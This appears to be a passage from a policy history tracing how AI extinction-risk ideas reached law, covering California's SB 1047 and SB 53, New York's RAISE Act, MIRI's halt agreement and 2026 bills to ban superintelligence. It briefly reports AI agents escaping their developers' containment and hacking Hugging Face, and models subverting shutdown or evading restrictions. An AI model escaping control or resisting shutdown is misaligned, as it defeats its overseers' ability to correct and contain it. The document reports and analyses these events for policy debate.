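California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of its sponsors, which links the bill directly to the AI risk movement. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that developers would have had to test these models, pay for an outside audit every year and keep the ability to shut them down promptly. The bill would also have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

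The shutdown rule concerns the same problem that MIRI worked on in 2015, but addresses a different part of it. A law can require a company to install an off-switch, but it cannot settle the question Soares and colleagues studied, which was how to build an AI that would not try to stop anyone from using the switch.

Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened against it, an unusual step, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Both chambers of the state legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost and so might miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

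In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) counts the bill and the Bletchley summit as signs of unprecedented concern about existential risk. Thorstad objects that such concern needs an equally strong argument behind it, and that the argument that AI will seek power is not strong enough. This objection is a problem for the bill's supporters, although the bill's rules would also have applied to people who used AI to make weapons, a danger that does not depend on AI seeking power.

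Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended a policy of "trust but verify". Companies would decide how to manage the risks but would have to publish their methods and evidence, and the state would check them. Wiener rewrote a second bill, SB 53, to follow this advice, as described in Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out its main duties:

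1. Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.
2. Publish a report before releasing a new frontier model.
3. Send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services.
4. Report critical safety incidents to the same office.

The law also protects employees who report dangers. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, even though Newsom had criticised a rule based on size, and it reserves the heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, including through a model evading its developer's control. It dropped the shutdown rule, the audits and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry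 had weakened the bill.

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. In its first big test, OpenAI's agents broke out of the environment meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho reports that the state did not consider the hack serious enough for the law's reporting rule. The law counts loss of control as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, and the hack hurt nobody. SB 1047 had a broader definition, which included a model acting on its own in ways that raised the risk of a catastrophe, so it might have covered the hack. Wiener said that Newsom should have signed that bill.

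Nine days after Pho's article, Newsom ordered officials to draw up recommendations by 16 November 2026 on kill switches, mandatory outside checks, wider incident reporting and auditors who work inside the companies. Wasil and colleagues had recommended such auditors to the federal government in 2024, borrowing the idea from the inspectors stationed at nuclear plants. For now, as Moses observes, no California law sets a safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

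### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, the original version would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

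The amended version, which she signed in March 2026, is much closer to California's law and no longer contains the ban. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the legislature also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, a $1 million fine is 0.002% of that revenue, while the EU could fine the company $1.5 billion. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, had already welcomed the plan to align the two states' laws.

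The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that the public will have no right to see these reports under the state's records law. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank, but it prevents outside researchers from learning from the incidents.

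New York was still preparing to enforce the Act in late 2026. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported that the state's new AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September. Governor Hochul suggested that the state might also require a kill switch. Companies have been able to register since 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, credits California's example for both states' laws.

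The table follows each idea to the rule that came closest to it.

| Idea | Origin | Provision | Level of uptake | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause human extinction | Bostrom and Yudkowsky; the 2023 statement | Von der Leyen's speech; a milder version in the Bletchley Declaration | 1: mention | No legal force |
| Governments should test frontier models | AI governance and alignment researchers | British and American safety institutes | 2: institution | Both governments renamed them in 2025 |
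| Companies should plan for dangerous abilities in advance | METR and Anthropic | Seoul promises; SB 53; RAISE Act | 3, then 4: binding duty | SB 53 in force; RAISE Act starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Computation can identify the riskiest models | Research on compute governance, including GovAI's | Reports to the US government above 10^26 operations | 4: binding duty | Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
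| General-purpose models need rules of their own | The Future of Life Institute, among others | EU duties above 10^25 operations | 4: binding duty | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Developers must be able to shut a model down | AI safety research; the Center for AI Safety's political arm | SB 1047 | 4, if it had become law | Newsom vetoed it; California and New York are considering kill switches |

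None of these measures limits how powerful a model a company may train. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act came closest to the fifth level because they could have blocked a model's release, but both governors rejected that power.

### Paying for staff in Washington

Some of this influence depended on who had access to officials when they needed advice. Open Philanthropy paid for much of that access through grants to think tanks such as CSET and RAND, and through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Remco Zwetsloot, a former CSET researcher, helped found Horizon in 2022. It trains people with technology expertise and pays them to work in government as fellows for a year or two.

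In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises his findings. The three senators chosen by Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer to help him with AI legislation each had one of these fellows on their staff. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed requiring companies to get a licence to build powerful AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments.

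This was legal, because a law from 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people who work temporarily in government. Critics cited by Politico still saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million and had personal ties to Anthropic's founders. They feared that talk of distant catastrophes would distract Congress from rules on present harms, which would cost the companies more. A licence might also protect the leading companies from competition. A licence costing $10 million, for example, would take 10% of a start-up's revenue of $100 million but only 0.02% of a larger company's revenue of $50 billion. The Washington Examiner quotes Tim Stretton, who works for a group that monitors government, as saying that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress".

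Supporters replied that Congress badly needed people who understood AI. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service, which suggests that they were not simply industry staff working in government temporarily. Founders Pledge advises donors and was recommending Horizon to them, so it is not neutral. The retention figure also makes the programme look more influential, since a fellow who stays can shape policy for decades.

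The money was small by Washington's standards. If a fellow costs $100,000 a year, 15 cost $1.5 million. Lazzaro notes that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. But a fellow may draft a senator's questions without having to ask for a meeting, as a lobbyist must.

Some effective altruists worried about closeness to the companies for a different reason. In the forum discussion *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, one commenter cited the campaigner Holly Elmore, who had written that many of the movement's institutions would not fund public campaigns for a pause for fear of losing influence with AI companies. If she was right, the companies benefited because these institutions asked for too little, not because they exaggerated the danger.

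Later events count against the simplest version of Politico's charge. A group that Open Philanthropy had funded co-sponsored SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. The state laws place their heaviest duties on large companies and spare small ones. The charge is more convincing about licensing, but Congress has not passed Blumenthal's plan or a similar one that a bipartisan group of senators proposed in 2024. It has passed no law on frontier models, so the fellows have had little effect on federal legislation so far.

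Even fewer experts work at the state level. Moses cites an estimate that only 15 people work full-time on AI safety legislation in California, and many of the specialists know one another. Two of Ziosi's co-authors work at GovAI, and two others have moved to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Michael Chen left Oxford for California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports from AI companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's expert group, has joined Anthropic, one of the companies required to file those reports.

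## What became of the call to halt the development of superintelligence?

In 2022 hardly anybody was asking governments to stop companies from building more powerful AI. By the end of 2026, legislators had introduced bills to impose such a halt in both the US Congress and the British Parliament. MIRI, which had long thought research more useful than politics, came to support a halt largely because it had lost hope in research.

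### Despair, then a change of plan

In late 2021, Yudkowsky thought the situation looked "incredibly grim" and saw no way out "through hard work alone" (MIRI, 2024). On 1 April 2022 he posted an article announcing "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. He meant most of it, although the date made it look like a joke. That June he listed more than 40 reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He was not yet campaigning for a ban. MIRI later explained that an international agreement had seemed so hard to reach that it had placed more hope in a technical solution, even though nobody had made much progress on one.

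On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It was the first such demand to be widely noticed. The Institute also called on governments to impose a pause if the laboratories did not quickly agree to one that outsiders could verify. Musk, Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the letter, and more than 30,000 people eventually joined them. None of the leading companies paused. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, two weeks before the letter appeared.

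Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. A week later, in TIME magazine, he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Under his proposal, countries would limit the computing power used in training, lower the limit as algorithms improved, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. MIRI said that the article was TIME's most visited page for a week, and that many people new to the subject reacted more sensibly than it had expected.

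MIRI changed its strategy that year. GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and in an autumn poll its researchers' median estimate was nine years until AGI. They doubted that anyone would solve alignment in that time. But the warnings from Hinton and Bengio, and the one-sentence statement about extinction, had made politicians more willing to listen.

Malo Bourgon, by then MIRI's chief executive, took part in a US Senate forum on AI in December 2023. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened it by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. In his written statement, Bourgon (2023), in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, asked for much more than MIRI had in 2016, when it advised against broad regulation:

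1. A new office would license the development of frontier models.
2. Until it existed, companies would have to test their models for dangerous abilities, and the American safety institute could stop development in an emergency.
3. A registry would record where advanced chips were, who owned them and what they were for.
4. The United States would lead a coalition of countries that agreed not to build AI smarter than humans until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe.

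Bourgon also pointed out a weakness in President Biden's executive order. The order required developers to report the results of safety tests but did not clearly require them to run any. A company that could choose whether to test would have a reason not to, because it would have to report any bad results.

In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It wrote that such efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to do so. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI researcher, disagreed in a footnote. She thought that MIRI was stronger at research, and that government advisers and AI companies needed strong technical arguments more than the public needed philosophical ones.

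### Four possible futures

Yudkowsky's moratorium was clearly out of reach in 2024, so MIRI also proposed an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technology that would let governments stop AI development if they later decided to. Someone who doubts that a halt is necessary could still want that option.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), by two members of MIRI's technical governance team, compares this plan with three alternatives and lists about 400 research questions. It rates how much each scenario would expose the world to four dangers, including a permanent bad outcome such as a global dictatorship.

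| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop AI development and eventually use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | The American government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies carry on with little government intervention | High | High | Medium | Medium |
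| Threat of Sabotage | Countries hold one another back by threatening to sabotage AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Light-Touch is closest to the present, but Barnett and Scher did not expect it to last, because governments would want more control once AI mattered to their armed forces. Threat of Sabotage depends on security at AI projects being good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough for rival states to see what is going on and interfere.

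The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and they seem to describe each scenario once it is under way, which favours a halt. The two researchers listed the difficulty of getting countries to agree to one as a separate drawback, and it is the main reason to doubt the plan.

### The book and the statement

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which presented MIRI's case to the general public. They argued that if anyone built a superintelligence using anything like current methods, everyone on Earth would die. The book became a New York Times bestseller, so it reached far more people than MIRI's papers had.

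The Future of Life Institute followed in October with a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Hinton and Bengio. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were not among the initial signatories. All three had signed the 2023 statement about extinction, which did not call for a halt to development.

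Bourgon had used the phrase "broad scientific consensus" for the same condition in his Senate statement. The phrase is too common to prove that the Future of Life Institute took it from him. But by 2025 the institute, which had asked for a six-month pause in 2023, was asking for much the same thing as Bourgon's organisation.

### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, MIRI's governance team published detailed rules for what each party could do under a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposed a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its executive council. Each could use its own intelligence services to check on the other.

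The argument for a halt does not depend on the book's near-certainty of extinction. Scher and colleagues thought a 10% chance was enough to justify one. They cited a 2023 survey in which 38% of the AI researchers who replied put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more.

The core of the agreement is a pair of compute thresholds:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
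| 10^22 to 10^24 | The coalition must approve and monitor the training |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden |

Training a model with 100 billion adjustable values on a trillion word fragments would take 6 × 10^23 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per value per fragment, so its developer would need approval. Training it on two trillion fragments would exceed the agreement's limit and be illegal. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the limit. The EU's extra duties for models with systemic risk begin at ten times the limit, and California's law on frontier models applies from a hundred times. People could keep using existing models, and the agreement would exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

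To enforce the thresholds, the coalition would have to know where the chips were. It would search for existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption, surprise inspections and informers, and track new ones from the few factories that can make them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility; 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one. The book had suggested a stricter limit of eight chips.

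Inspectors would at first need physical access to the monitored chips, to check that the owners were running existing models and not training new ones. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of this checking.

The most controversial part is a ban on research that would make general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues called such bans "normally a bad idea", but saw no alternative. They cited an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third every year. At that rate, the coalition would eventually have to monitor home computers. A single discovery can also speed up progress without warning, as the transformer did when it brought about two years' worth of ordinary progress at once.

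Scher and colleagues thought the research ban was enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Officials would interview these people and protect whistleblowers. This is probably the weakest part of the plan, because inspectors can count chips but have no similar way to track new algorithms, which can exist in one person's notebook.

Countries that refused to join would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If members found anyone working towards superintelligence, they would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then escalate to other ways of disrupting the project. The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggested conditions for ending it, such as a record of researchers solving alignment problems over several years.

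They acknowledged that under a halt the world would lose useful technology, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might leak secrets. A government could also misuse the power to monitor computers and researchers. But they argued that continuing development would be worse for freedom, because a successful superintelligence might give unrivalled power to one to ten people. They also admitted that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to sign, and described smaller steps that could come first, such as sharing information.

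### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had already proposed stopping the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law. On 3 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents escaped their developers' control, Sanders announced a bill aimed at superintelligence itself. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. He and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the bill on 23 September.

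Sanders and Casar's summary of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act defines superintelligence in two ways. An AI qualifies if it matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The word "matches" extends the ban from superintelligence to AGI.

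The bill would do four main things:

1. Permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence.
2. Pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules and a review process in place.
3. Have the department monitor frontier models, and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.
4. Direct the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

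One of the dangerous abilities is subverting shutdown commands, the problem MIRI had tried to solve with mathematics a decade earlier. After the pause, companies would have to submit their plans before developing a model and get the department's approval before releasing it. People who broke the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a common term for legal dissolution.

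Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who thought an "existential catastrophe" was the most likely outcome of the current path.

The bill will not pass in its present form soon. The Congress in which Sanders and Casar introduced it ends on 3 January 2027, and unfinished bills lapse with it. Democrats won control of both houses in the midterm elections, but President Trump opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each house. In November Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, the process I. J. Good described in 1965 in which AI designs better AI. Casar thought some Republicans might support this bill.

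### The British bill

The campaign group ControlAI wrote the British bill, which Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced on 8 September 2026. He told the Commons that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under human control, and that building one in Britain would put "a rogue power" inside the country's data centres.

In its draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* avoids comparing machines with human intelligence. A superintelligence is an AI that can seriously damage national security because it can defeat or get around the government, armed forces, intelligence services and police. No one could wait for proof of that, so the draft also deals with three kinds of precursor:

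1. Resources, above all computing power. Large suppliers would have to keep a register of their customers, how much each one used and for what.
2. Skills, such as hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money or developing weapons without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these, for example by filtering their training data.
3. Accelerants, meaning breakthroughs that would bring superintelligence much closer. The draft names automated AI research, and working on it intentionally would be a crime.

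Trying to build a superintelligence, or recklessly risking its creation, could lead to life imprisonment. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $5 billion, compared with $1 million for a first violation of New York's RAISE Act. The company could not defend itself by showing that it had meant well or had followed a voluntary code.

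*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill. The government replied that it was not the right approach. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support.

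The campaign may still lead to measures narrower than a ban. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government was exploring targeted action on national security risks. MPs also continued to raise the subject. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, reported that a Welsh nationalist MP planned to call for binding rules and an international agreement in a debate on 26 October.

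Both bills are attempts to reach the fifth level of policy uptake, at which a government restricts development. Although a halt has influential supporters, neither government has adopted the idea, so it currently has no legal force.

### What the companies did themselves

Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause if its models outpaced its safeguards, and OpenAI and Meta made similar commitments in 2025. In September 2026 the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cited these commitments in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* and complained that none of the three companies had taken meaningful steps to keep them.

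Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

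The effect on the race is probably tiny. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of two to three days. That is plausible because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, and a delay at one company does not stop the others. But Anthropic postponed a major training run without a law forcing it to, which no leading company agreed to do when the Future of Life Institute asked in 2023.

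### Would a ban cover today's models?

In an opinion piece for the libertarian magazine Reason, Del Schlangen argued that the American bill would outlaw AI that people already use. Besides banning superintelligence, the bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" characteristics, which it defines as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it.

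Schlangen's best evidence is the sponsors' own statement, when they announced the bill, that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait. He also cited a November estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, so a developer who was unsure whether a model qualified would be taking a serious risk.

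Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems. It would not pause a simple program that sorts photographs, but that does not address Schlangen's point about frontier models. A supporter could reply that the bill is meant to cover frontier models, since its sponsors think companies have already gone too far, and that the new department could supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. In that case, the sponsors should be clear that they want to ban some existing products as well as a future technology.

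The British draft has a similar problem, because it treats work designed to materially improve a model's hacking skills as helping to develop superintelligence. A company that trains a model to find security flaws so that engineers can fix them may also be making it a better hacker.

MIRI's compute thresholds are clearer, because a developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts. They also don't restrict existing models, but this has become a weakness. Scher and colleagues wanted development to stop before anyone trained an AI that could do much of the work of AI research. They warned that after that point, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. If METR's estimate is right, that point may be close, and an agreement that was adequate in 2025 would now need stricter controls.

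### What if a rival cheats?

A country could sign an agreement and then build superintelligence in secret, so Scher and colleagues designed the inspections on the assumption that members would not trust one another. Whether inspections would work depends mainly on how many chips a secret project needs.

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^27 operations to train. At 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, a country would need about 63,000 H100s to train it in a year. The chips would cost around $2 billion and use as much electricity as a town, so other countries' intelligence services would have a good chance of finding them. But if better algorithms cut the requirement to 10^25 operations, about 630 chips, costing $20 million, would be enough. A government could hide those in an ordinary office building. With the requirement falling by two-thirds every year, that reduction would take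 a little over four years.

This is why MIRI wants to restrict research and find existing chips. It also means the agreement gets harder to verify the longer countries wait. Scher and colleagues conceded that leaders might one day have to choose between the risk of a secret project and the risk of leaving the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

### Should one country stop first?

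People who want to slow AI down disagree about whether a country should stop before its rivals do. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. He answered that no other industry may rely on voluntary promises based on its own tolerance for risk. This is a good argument for regulation, but it does not address competition from China.

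MIRI's own estimates support the critics. Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause as long as the one in the 2023 letter would therefore use up the whole lead. They thought that even if the United States and China both stopped, developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years unless the halt was global.

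Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier asked Trump and President Xi Jinping to make an enforceable deal. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Sanders also wants Trump to negotiate with Xi, so the disagreement is mostly about whether the United States should halt development first. Doing so might show China that the United States was serious, or it might give away its strongest leverage.

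Britain would lose less by stopping first, but it would also achieve less. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google could train its models in other countries. In September the British government rejected a separate proposal for a legal "kill switch" on similar grounds. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) summarises the government's position that blocking dangerous models at home would do little if developers could still build them abroad.

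A guest contributor to RUSI, a British defence think tank, drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that no state gains from a technology that nobody can control. Britain should therefore ban superintelligence on its own soil, the contributor wrote, and then persuade other countries to join the ban. The MPs and peers who wrote to Burnham suggested starting with the G20, a group of major economies, whose presidency Britain will hold in 2027.

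## Why did governments put rapid deployment ahead of restraint?

British ministers who turned down the superintelligence bill in 2026 were keeping to a policy that several Western governments had adopted the year before. These governments wanted companies to build AI quickly and everyone else to use it, and they worried that strict rules would hinder this. Most of their reasons had little to do with MIRI or its allies.

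### The change of course

President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. It was not obvious what would replace it. Two months earlier, Transformer had reported that some of Trump's advisers strongly opposed regulation while others, notably Elon Musk, were very worried about AI's risks. Three days into his term, Trump signed a new order that made "global AI dominance" the aim of American policy.

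In February, Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to the summits at Bletchley and Seoul. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. About 60 countries, including China, signed the closing declaration, but the United States and Britain did not.

Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would focus on crime and national security and would not deal with bias or free speech. The institute kept testing frontier models, so the renaming changed less than critics had feared.

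In June 2025 the American institute dropped "safety" from its name and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, left in July 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November CAISI still had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House. Outsiders therefore have little way of knowing what its tests find.

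WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, gives it a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This followed Trump's announcement, reported in IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026), that he would officially rename artificial intelligence. Federal agencies now use "super intelligence", a term Bostrom had made famous as a warning, for AI in general, including software that people already use. Some experts told Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, that the term was more aspirational than accurate.

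The White House set out its AI programme in July 2025 in *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Most of the plan's more than 90 measures aimed to speed up data centre permits, cut rules and increase exports. But the administration also proposed research on how to understand and control AI systems, and told CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks. It kept some of the safety movement's ideas but dropped those that imposed duties on companies.

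Trump's allies also tried to stop the states from imposing their own duties. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, as part of a large budget bill. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed a compromise with Ted Cruz of Texas and then abandoned it less than 24 hours later, as Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

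Later proposals offered something in exchange. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan that a safety group criticised for doing too little about "dangers of advanced AI". In July 2026 both were among the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the act would require large developers to publish risk frameworks, report incidents and pay for independent audits. California's SB 53 requires the frameworks and incident reports but not the audits.

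Europe moved in the same direction, though not as far. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) explains that the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, moving the start dates from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for some and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for others. One reason was that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready. Another was a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, which blamed heavy regulation for part of Europe's weak growth.

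These duties cover uses such as screening job applicants, which had never been the early organisations' main concern. The duties for the most powerful models stayed in place, so Europe did not single out the fear of superintelligence, and the people who lost most in this case were those who worried about discrimination.

### Rivalry with China

If a rule slows American companies but not Chinese ones, the United States could lose a military and economic advantage. China can reason the same way about its own companies, so the two countries are in much the same position as the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race model.

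The argument that the US had to deploy AI quickly to stay ahead of its rivals was already common in Washington under Biden. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* cites an October 2024 speech by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, who warned that rivals could gain an advantage by deploying AI faster, even if American models were better. The institute, which is critical of the technology industry, calls this the Trump administration's "headlining message". On the day Trump took office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower price. Trump called it a wake-up call. In September 2026 he was still promising to preserve the lead over China while leaving companies to regulate themselves.

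But the administration sometimes allowed chip sales to China that a government concerned above all with staying ahead would have blocked. In August 2025 it let Nvidia sell a weakened chip there in return for 15% of the revenue, and that December it agreed to sales of a much stronger one for 25%. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask whether political or industry pressure affected such decisions.

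China also regulates its AI companies. Since August 2023 it has required them to register their chatbots and submit them to security reviews before offering them to the public. These rules are mostly about political content, so they do little to prevent loss of control, but they show that a country can regulate AI and still compete. Britain and the EU did not have the lead in AI, so fear of losing it cannot explain their choices.

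### Sears on great powers and threats to humanity

In his doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), the political scientist Nathan Sears asked why powerful states so often fail to act on dangers that threaten everyone, including themselves. In international relations, securitisation means persuading people that something is a threat urgent enough to justify extraordinary measures. Leaders usually do this for threats to their own country. When the threat is to all humanity, scholars call it macrosecuritisation. Sears argued that macrosecuritisation tends to fail when the great powers do not agree, because leaders go back to asking how the danger affects their own nation's position.

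The clearest case is the attempt to control atomic energy in 1946. Scientists had convinced many officials that atomic bombs endangered civilisation, and the United States proposed an international authority to own the most dangerous materials and plants. The United States wanted inspections working before it gave up its bombs. The Soviet Union, which was already building its own, wanted the American bombs destroyed first. Both governments understood how destructive the weapons were, but each was more afraid of being the weaker side while the other kept them.

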